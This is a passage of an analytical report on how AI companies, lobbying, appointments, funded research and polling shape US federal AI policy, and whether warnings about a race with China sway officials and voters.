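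The foundation's network may have had more effect on how officials thought about the race with China. Robert Work treated AI as one of several technologies that could give the military an edge. After the release of ChatGPT, some Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* attributes versions of this belief to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and researchers at RAND. Officials may therefore have started with their own fear of China and adopted a more extreme version from AI companies and the researchers around them.

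Officials and companies can both shape the same decision, so it is more useful to ask who influenced each part of it than which group decided. Defense officials had identified China as a competitor before researchers with philanthropic and industry connections developed the plan for the chip controls. Officials then imposed the plan over Nvidia's objections, and equipment makers helped narrow the rules.

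### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Some observations would be easier to explain if officials and events drive policy.

| Observation | Why it would support this view | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hold a position before companies argue for it | Companies can't have caused a belief that came first | They may have helped those officials get their jobs |
| Policy moves against a united industry | No company wanted the result | A rival or investor may have encouraged it privately |
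| Companies change their position and officials don't follow | Officials are not taking their views from companies | They may be listening to different companies |
| Officials without ties to industry or its funders reach the same decision | Personal connections can't explain it | They may rely on the same experts |

The closest case of policy moving against a united industry came in June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable model voluntarily. They then imposed export controls, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its newest model to about 20 approved partners. One AI executive called the result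 "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The industry wanted a formal process but was afraid to push for one. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes an adviser to the leading developers as saying companies were "walking on eggshells".

Even then, a company had a part in the decision. Jassy, whose company invests in Anthropic, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said he was answering a request from the administration. *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic suffered because it had not courted Trump as other companies had. The restrictions on OpenAI suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong,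 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both Anthropic models by July 1.

The order of events supports this view for the race framing, but not yet for the China argument. Work, the commission and Biden's officials used competition with China to call for spending, recruitment and export controls, all of which gave the government more to do. Mark Zuckerberg was already using it to argue against restrictions on American companies in April 2018, four months before Congress created the commission. The case that companies only repeat what officials believe would be much stronger if there were evidence that officials used competition with China to argue against restrictions before companies did.

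## The channels through which companies reach federal decisions

To influence a federal decision, a company can pay lobbyists, speak to the president, hire people from government or place its own people there, submit comments and draft text, fund research, or promise to regulate itself. Researchers have studied most of these channels carefully in other industries, but much less in AI.

### Two studies of industry influence on AI policy

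*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. They included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

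| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release or withhold | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
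| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The China argument is a form of agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues write that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. They cite one interview with foundation staff and one news article. This evidence shows that companies were using the argument by early 2024, but not how often they used it or whether it worked.

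Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Experts had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

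The most common arguments they recorded against regulation were that it stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third. Some of these appeals were about Europe falling behind, so the China argument probably appeared in even fewer articles.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles that experts collected but only 3% of those from Reuters. The mechanisms were also hard to identify. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they discussed it.

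Neither study measures whether companies changed a decision. That would require comparing decisions companies tried to influence with similar ones they left alone. Wei and colleagues recorded what well-placed people believed, which is evidence of a reputation for influence. Birhane and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results can't establish causal effects, recorded what journalists reported, so they would miss a successful private conversation and count a public campaign that failed.

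### Direct lobbying

Lobbyists meet legislators, officials and their staff, explain how a proposal would affect a client, and suggest changes. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and that congressional staff feel as if they are losing when they debate a company's statistics on the company's terms.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The larger technology companies spend more:

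| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | One quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.9 million (July–September) |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million (January–March) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | $3.57 million (April–June) |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.69 million (April–June) |

The 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which attributes them to Bloomberg. The 2026 figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*. Meta's spending has barely grown, and was $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The recent surge comes largely from companies that used to spend little,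 such as Anthropic, whose spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later.

AI companies have far more money than groups concerned with civil rights and AI risk, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. But some of the companies' money supports regulation. Anthropic, which wants binding rules, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Other industries also lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government found that ASCAP, a songwriters' organization, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did in 2025.

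Public lobbying records leave out much of how companies influence federal decisions. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that organizations must file a form each quarter if they discuss specific laws or regulations with decision-makers or their staff. The forms give total lobbying spending and a list of subjects, but not how much the company spent on each subject or which side it took. In the spring of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, so much of Meta's spending may have had nothing to do with AI safety. The forms also don't name the officials whom lobbyists met. Federal law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who telephones the president rarely counts. The totals also exclude campaign donations and grants to think tanks.

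Even complete figures would not show what the money achieved. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with their clients, rather than trying to change minds. Legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff to work on, so lobbyists give these allies free research, draft text and news of what other legislators intend. That help lets them do more on the client's issue. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would make little sense if their job were persuasion.

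Suppose a senator already believes that safety rules would help China. A company gives the senator figures on Chinese models, questions for a hearing and an amendment that weakens a bill. The bill may now fail, and the company has influenced the decision without persuading anyone. The senator's speeches about China would have sounded much the same without the company's help.

### Personal access to the president

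A president can change an executive order after a single conversation, so an executive who reaches the president doesn't have to win over a committee or an agency first. The best-known example is the calls technology executives made before Trump cancelled the signing of his AI order in May 2026.

Donations can help companies gain access to officials. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that Trump dropped the custom of limiting donations to his inauguration and that the AI industry was among the donors giving millions. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, believes these donations produced "clear 'returns'" in policy. But Trump already wanted to deregulate AI, so the donations may not have caused the favorable policies that followed.

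The best evidence that donors get more access comes from an experiment in Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). The researchers worked with a campaign group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, the mention of donations almost certainly caused the difference. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

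In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang studied White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015. Companies' share prices tended to rise around their executives' meetings with senior officials, and the companies tended to win more government contracts afterward. After Trump's unexpected win in 2016, shares of companies with access to the Obama White House did worse than those of similar companies without it, so investors evidently valued that access. The gains may have come more from contracts than from rules, and companies that already expect good news may be more likely to seek meetings.

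### Appointments and the revolving door

Former officials sell their knowledge and connections to companies, and people from industry take government jobs where they can make policy themselves. This movement between government and industry is known as the revolving door.

OpenAI had three outside lobbyists in 2023 and 15 by mid-2024, including the former senator Norm Coleman, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may have been unrelated to the hire, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest investor and an obvious company to invite.

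In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Mirko Draca, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the effect of connections from that of skill by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, although they knew as much about policy as before. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. Clients were therefore paying partly for access to a particular person. The revenue figures don't show whether clients got better laws for their money.

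Movement from industry into government is harder to study because nothing comparable to a senator's departure separates an appointee's connections from his opinions. Trump's second administration recruited several of its AI officials from technology investors and companies:

- David Sacks came from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of technology investments, and the White House gave him waivers from ethics rules.
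- Sriram Krishnan, who became a senior White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.
- Michael Kratsios, who became the president's science and technology adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI.

*653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, by the campaign group Tech Oversight, lists Sacks among the industry-backed allies in the administration who support overriding state AI laws. His investments gave him a reason to oppose strict rules. But he might well have opposed them anyway, and Trump may have chosen him because they agreed. In that case the appointment resulted from Trump's views, although Sacks could still use his position to shape the details of policy and decide which companies could make their case.

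Companies that want regulation recruit officials too, as Anthropic did with Ben Buchanan. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI. Some expected it to matter more once binding rules exist, because the people who wrote those rules would be valuable to the companies that have to follow them.

Companies can also help pay for staff inside government. One interviewee said that some government posts are funded only if an outside party pays, and technology companies have supported positions for technical specialists in Congress. A former staffer thought that technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. If so, the reason could be industry influence or a better understanding of the technology.

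### Public comments and drafted text

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it usually has to publish the text, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies and the White House also request comments on broader plans, such as the AI Action Plan, for which OpenAI wrote a submission in 2025. A company can also draft the wording it wants. Amodei published his outline for legislation, but lobbyists and staff exchange most suggested text privately.

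*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes agencies made afterward. Agencies tended to move their final rules toward what business commenters had asked for, but not toward what other groups wanted. This is stronger evidence than a list of meetings because it connects what businesses requested with what agencies did. It doesn't show whether agencies deferred to businesses or found their comments more useful.

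Later studies are less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Love suggests that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. A company whose comment is cited in a final rule may therefore have had no effect on the binding text.

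In a paper from November 2026, Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and analyzed the 2,664 that had enough substance. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings are the opposite of the theory the study set out to test, which holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

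Companies may not need to cite much, because an official may trust a developer's account of its own model without cited sources. They may also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited laws and other legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers also didn't measure what the government did with the submissions it received. Their finding makes it less likely that companies dominate this channel through the volume of their evidence, but companies could still dominate it in other ways.

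Public comments probably matter less in AI safety than in most areas of regulation, because most federal AI policy doesn't have to go through a public comment process.

### Funded research and think tanks

Officials who lack technical knowledge rely on experts, many of whom AI companies employ or fund. A company can pay for university research, give academics access to computing power they could not afford, or support a think tank. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support people whose sincere beliefs happen to suit them. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which lobbyists help like-minded legislators.

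*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a 2024 article in which seventeen academics argued that strict AI rules should rest on strong evidence of risk. Five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry positions that the article did not mention. A later note disclosed only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation by stressing scientific uncertainty.

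The missing disclosures were a failure, since readers might have judged the article differently with them. But Casper and colleagues count twelve authors without such ties, and a demand for good evidence is not wrong just because companies benefit from it. They also warn against treating everyone who makes this demand as a single group.

The effect on policy is easier to measure with charities. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) found that a charity became more likely to comment on the same federal rules as a company soon after receiving a donation from it, and that their comments tended to be similar. When such a charity had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comments. An official who hears the same view from both may treat them as independent, unaware that the company funds the charity.

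Nobody has done a comparable study of AI think tanks. Such a study would also need to cover philanthropic money, because foundations worried about catastrophic risk have funded much of the research that favors stricter rules.

### Voluntary commitments

A company can also reduce the demand for a law by doing part of what the law would require. Legislators have limited time and may give lower priority to a problem that industry appears to be handling. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that such promises set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what companies already do.

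Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using experiments about environmental protection with voters, activists and government officials. In all three groups, people became less interested in strict government rules when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary measures. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The September 2026 accord comes close to that condition, since most of the leading American developers signed it.

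People's answers in an experiment may not predict what a government does. Biden still imposed testing and reporting requirements three months after the 2023 commitments. Voluntary promises can even make a law easier to pass, because companies that already follow a practice have less reason to fight a rule that requires it.

### Why blocking a rule is easier than obtaining one

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington over four years. About 60% of the campaigns they studied failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, even when their opponents spent heavily.

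The study shows that a large lobbying budget is a poor guide to who will win a particular dispute, but money may still matter more than these results suggest. Existing policy partly reflects earlier victories by wealthy groups, who then only have to defend it. Rich and poor groups are also often on the same side, so comparing the two sides' total resources can hide what any one company achieved.

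Existing policy has an advantage largely because making a law takes so many steps. A bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each house, survive negotiations over a final text, and get the president's signature. If it has an independent 70% chance at each of these six steps, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. An opponent who halves its chance at one step cuts this to about 6%, while a supporter who guarantees success at one step raises it only to about 17%.

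An opponent can also concentrate on one committee chair or on enough senators to sustain a filibuster, while supporters need allies at every stage. Delay helps the opponent too, because a bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress has to start again. Joseph Hoefer, who lobbies on AI, told Bloomberg Government that legislators have less appetite for sweeping bills in a midterm election year because passing one could look like a victory for the other party.

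This may be why technology companies have rarely sought rules against their competitors the way Stigler's railroads did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such rules in recent decades. Stopping a safety bill is much easier for a company than getting Congress to pass a law that favors it.

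Companies that want new laws face the same obstacles. Anthropic needs a statute to get mandatory testing, and companies that want Congress to override state AI laws need one too. Failure to get a law doesn't show that either group lacks influence or isn't really trying.

Executive policy takes far fewer steps than legislation in Congress. The president can issue or cancel an order alone, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after about a day of talks. A company with access can therefore win or lose a favorable decision quickly, and existing policy protects it much less than it does in Congress.

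Most bills fail whether or not anyone invokes China, so the lack of a federal AI safety law is weak evidence that the China argument works. Better evidence would be a bill that had enough support to pass until legislators turned against it because of China.

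## Whether the China argument persuades officials and voters

Money and access can get a company a meeting with an official, but a warning about China may not change the official's mind. Researchers could in principle run an experiment to test whether such warnings persuade officials.

### What a good test would look like

To test whether the China argument persuades people, a researcher could recruit many similar people and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would read that a specific binding rule, such as mandatory safety testing before release, would let China overtake the United States. The second would read an equally long argument against the same rule that didn't mention China, perhaps that testing would raise prices. The third would read nothing. Everyone would then say whether they supported the rule. If support was lower in the first group than in the third,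 the China argument persuades people. If it was also lower than in the second, the China argument is more persuasive than an ordinary objection.

The researcher could also vary the messenger, as Kalla and Broockman did when they told some congressional offices that their visitors were donors. If the argument moved officials only when a donor made it, its success would be due to the money.

Federal officials are hard to test this way, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose all 535 members of Congress took part, in two groups of about 267, and roughly half supported the rule. The smallest difference between the groups that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is about 12 percentage points (√(16 × 0.25 / 267) ≈ 0.12). It could miss a smaller effect, even one large enough to decide a close vote.

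No published experiment appears to have tested whether the China argument reduces federal officials' support for a specific AI safety rule. The closest studies involved ordinary Americans or state legislators and measured different outcomes.

### The closest experiments

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early one, before ChatGPT, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article in one of three versions:

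- a National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

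The official's call to stay ahead barely changed participants' answers. Only Musk's warning against racing had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's message may have had little effect because even the participants who read no article had just learned of an arms race. Neither statement that participants rated mentioned a rule on American developers. Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

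The best evidence on legislators comes from *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023). The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. Each story or piece of expert information emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff 2024).

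The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended a webinar. Stories raised the engagement rate of offices by 34% relative to the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics in either party.

An emailed story about China gets a state legislator's attention, but so does one about a wrongful arrest. A click also doesn't show what the legislator concluded from the story. A legislator who reads about Chinese AI might want fewer rules, more research money or tighter chip controls. State legislators have little responsibility for national security, so members of Congress might respond more strongly to the same email.

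Other messages can reduce support for AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those who saw them became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. This result may not apply to the China argument, because the environmental messages made AI look less harmful, whereas the China argument leaves the danger as it was and adds a drawback to dealing with it.

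### People can find an argument convincing and still want the rule

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their opinion. In August 2025 it asked 1,202 adults about a proposed rule for AI that makes important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. The AI would have to pass tests by the government or an approved outsider before general use. The questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains five arguments for the rule and five against.

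A majority of participants found each argument for and against the rule convincing. Sixty percent of all participants and 65% of Republicans found the opposing argument that "being so cautious will hurt innovation" convincing. In the end, 79% of all participants and 84% of Republicans favored the rule.

None of the ten arguments mentioned China. The same survey included a similar argument in its questions about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which fire without human control. The case against the treaty included the claim that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. The program's summary, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 60–64% found the opposing arguments convincing, yet 74% favored the treaty.

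This argument applies the China argument's reasoning to weapons, where the disadvantage would be more direct, and most people still wanted the restriction. But the survey had no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so support might have been higher without them. Participants also heard both sides in one sitting, while an official in a private meeting may hear only one.

These results suggest treating lobbyists' reports of success with caution, because an official can sincerely agree that China is a serious concern and still vote for the rule.

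### Polls about safety and the American lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the measured share depends on the response scale and the cutoff. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 56% rated it 8 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that used verbal choices instead of numbers. In that survey, 43% called leading the world "extremely" or "very" important, and 34% called it "somewhat" important.

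Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. The warning that rules would make the United States lose its lead therefore depends on a belief that few voters hold. The warning might still worry them, since a country that is behind also has reason to hurry.

Neither organization mentioned a downside to leading, but a poll reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) did. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less favorable than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a survey a year earlier, a majority also preferred stricter rules that made American companies less competitive globally, but a majority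 supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's development.

People can therefore want both US leadership in AI and rules for it. Older Americans are an example. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In an AI Policy Institute poll the same month, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

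The China argument can persuade some voters even when a majority still favors safety. Suppose 75% of voters support a rule when nobody mentions China, and 58% support it after hearing that China would benefit. A pollster who asks only the second question will report that voters choose safety and miss the 17-point drop. Measuring that drop requires putting both versions of the question to similar groups of people.

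### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of policies and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
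| Required review of models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| A local data center with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% | 38% |

Support for an identically worded local ban rose from 38% to 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules. Voters judged the ban against the alternative offered, so they might also respond differently to an argument that presents Chinese dominance as the only alternative to deregulation than to one that offers moderate rules. In this group of questions, the institute did not ask voters to choose between safety standards and the lead over China.

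A poll question can also assume a point that is in dispute. Kahn reports a May 2026 poll of Republicans by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In that poll, 79% supported government testing before release, and 87% supported a power to block models "that pose a national security threat". Blocking is the stronger measure, but the question about it assumed that the models were dangerous.

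In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters anonymous quotations from public figures, including David Sacks, one of the best-known promoters of the AI race with China. His call to "help our companies win" by removing red tape had 35% agreement and 21% disagreement, while Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment had 60% agreement. The Sacks quotation did not mention China, and naming him might have changed the result among voters who trust or dislike him.

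Many of these polls come from groups with an interest in the result. The Institute for Family Studies, which published Toscano and Stone's work, opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that a coalition of artists and other creative workers commissioned while seeking protection from AI. Such sponsors have little reason to look for the wording that makes the China argument most effective. Still, the University of Maryland's work also found support for regulation, as did *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries in which support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

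Voters also support restricting China's access to AI. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 63% of voters wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In the institute's 2026 poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

### Advertising and paid influencers

Technology companies and investors have paid to warn the public about competition with China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China, according to Transformer. The advertisements urged Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, separately argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

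In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new $100 million network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reports that the network promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". An offshoot, Build American AI, then prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

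Some of the persuasion is harder to recognize as advertising. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, notes that WIRED found that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to make videos that present China as a technological threat. Viewers might discount the message if they knew about the payment.

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how these campaigns affected support for AI safety rules. The spending shows only that sponsors expected the message to help. They may have been trying to reach legislators rather than voters, since a legislator who sees the advertisements might conclude that voters care about the race with China.

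There is little evidence from 2017 to 2019 that public talk about China spread to Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from those years with 1,477 from members of Congress. Public attention tended to come before congressional attention, but only for AI in general or its economic benefits. Competition with other countries featured in about 4% of the public's tweets and 13% of Congress's, so legislators probably weren't learning to talk about China from their constituents. These findings are correlational, and the data predate ChatGPT and the recent campaigns.

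### Chinese accounts and the opposition to data centers

Some opponents of AI regulation had been arguing that restrictions would help China. In 2026 they also began accusing China of being behind the demand for restrictions, especially on new data centers.

Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the fullest case. The institute, a nonprofit that favors American leadership in computing, points to three kinds of evidence:

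- Chinese state media criticized American data centers for raising electricity prices.
- A network of American nonprofits that opposes data centers gets money from a US businessman in Shanghai, and has worked with Chinese state media.
- Foundations tied to European billionaires have funded American groups that want a moratorium on new data centers.

The state media coverage is public, and the donations may well deserve disclosure, but the donors are Swiss and British, not the Chinese government. The institute also infers coordination because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed a letter asking for one. Ordinary campaigners also ask legislators for bills and sometimes get them, so the timing doesn't distinguish a foreign operation from domestic lobbying.

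In June, OpenAI published stronger evidence that covert operations exist. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. The operators of one group posed as Americans and produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The other group criticized American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

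OpenAI placed the operation in the lowest category of a scale for how far influence operations spread. Most of the posts it identified got little or no visible engagement, and it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". OpenAI needs data centers and so has a reason to play up foreign interference, which makes its finding that the operation achieved little more believable.

Showing that China created the opposition would require evidence that Chinese messages reached many people and changed their views, or that Chinese money paid for campaigns that would not otherwise have happened. The available evidence suggests that China did not create it. The fake accounts posted links to real news stories about electricity prices, so the complaint was already circulating. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to WNYC's *The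 theory taking the rich by storm*. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments, but thought the opponents were real people with real opinions. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities.

The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was planning a huge data center in Utah, accused two local organizations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. He alleged that one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had received millions of dollars, but its tax documents show revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

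Commentators still used OpenAI's report against critics of the industry. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cited it to warn that some countries will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI. Rosen (2026) wrote in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that China's covert efforts made Sanders's own efforts look even worse, though he conceded that the operation seemed to have had little effect. If so, readers can learn something about China's intentions from the operation but almost nothing about Sanders, and a fake account repeating a complaint about electricity prices does not make the complaint less accurate.

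People who want safety rules can also face the accusation. In April, Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk from AI that included two Chinese scholars. Transformer reports that Kelly said American lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. An official who fears that charge might keep quiet about a rule they still support, and a survey of opinions would not show this effect.

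Officials took up the theory. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that some opposition to data centers was "foreign-sourced dark money". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence. His request shows that the claim can put a subject on a committee's agenda, but it doesn't prove that he believed the theory.

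### What insiders' testimony can show

People who work in Washington often say that mentioning China gets results. Their accounts deserve some weight because they hear private conversations that no survey covers, and because the claim comes from China specialists such as Samm Sacks as well as from lobbyists, who have more to gain from making it.

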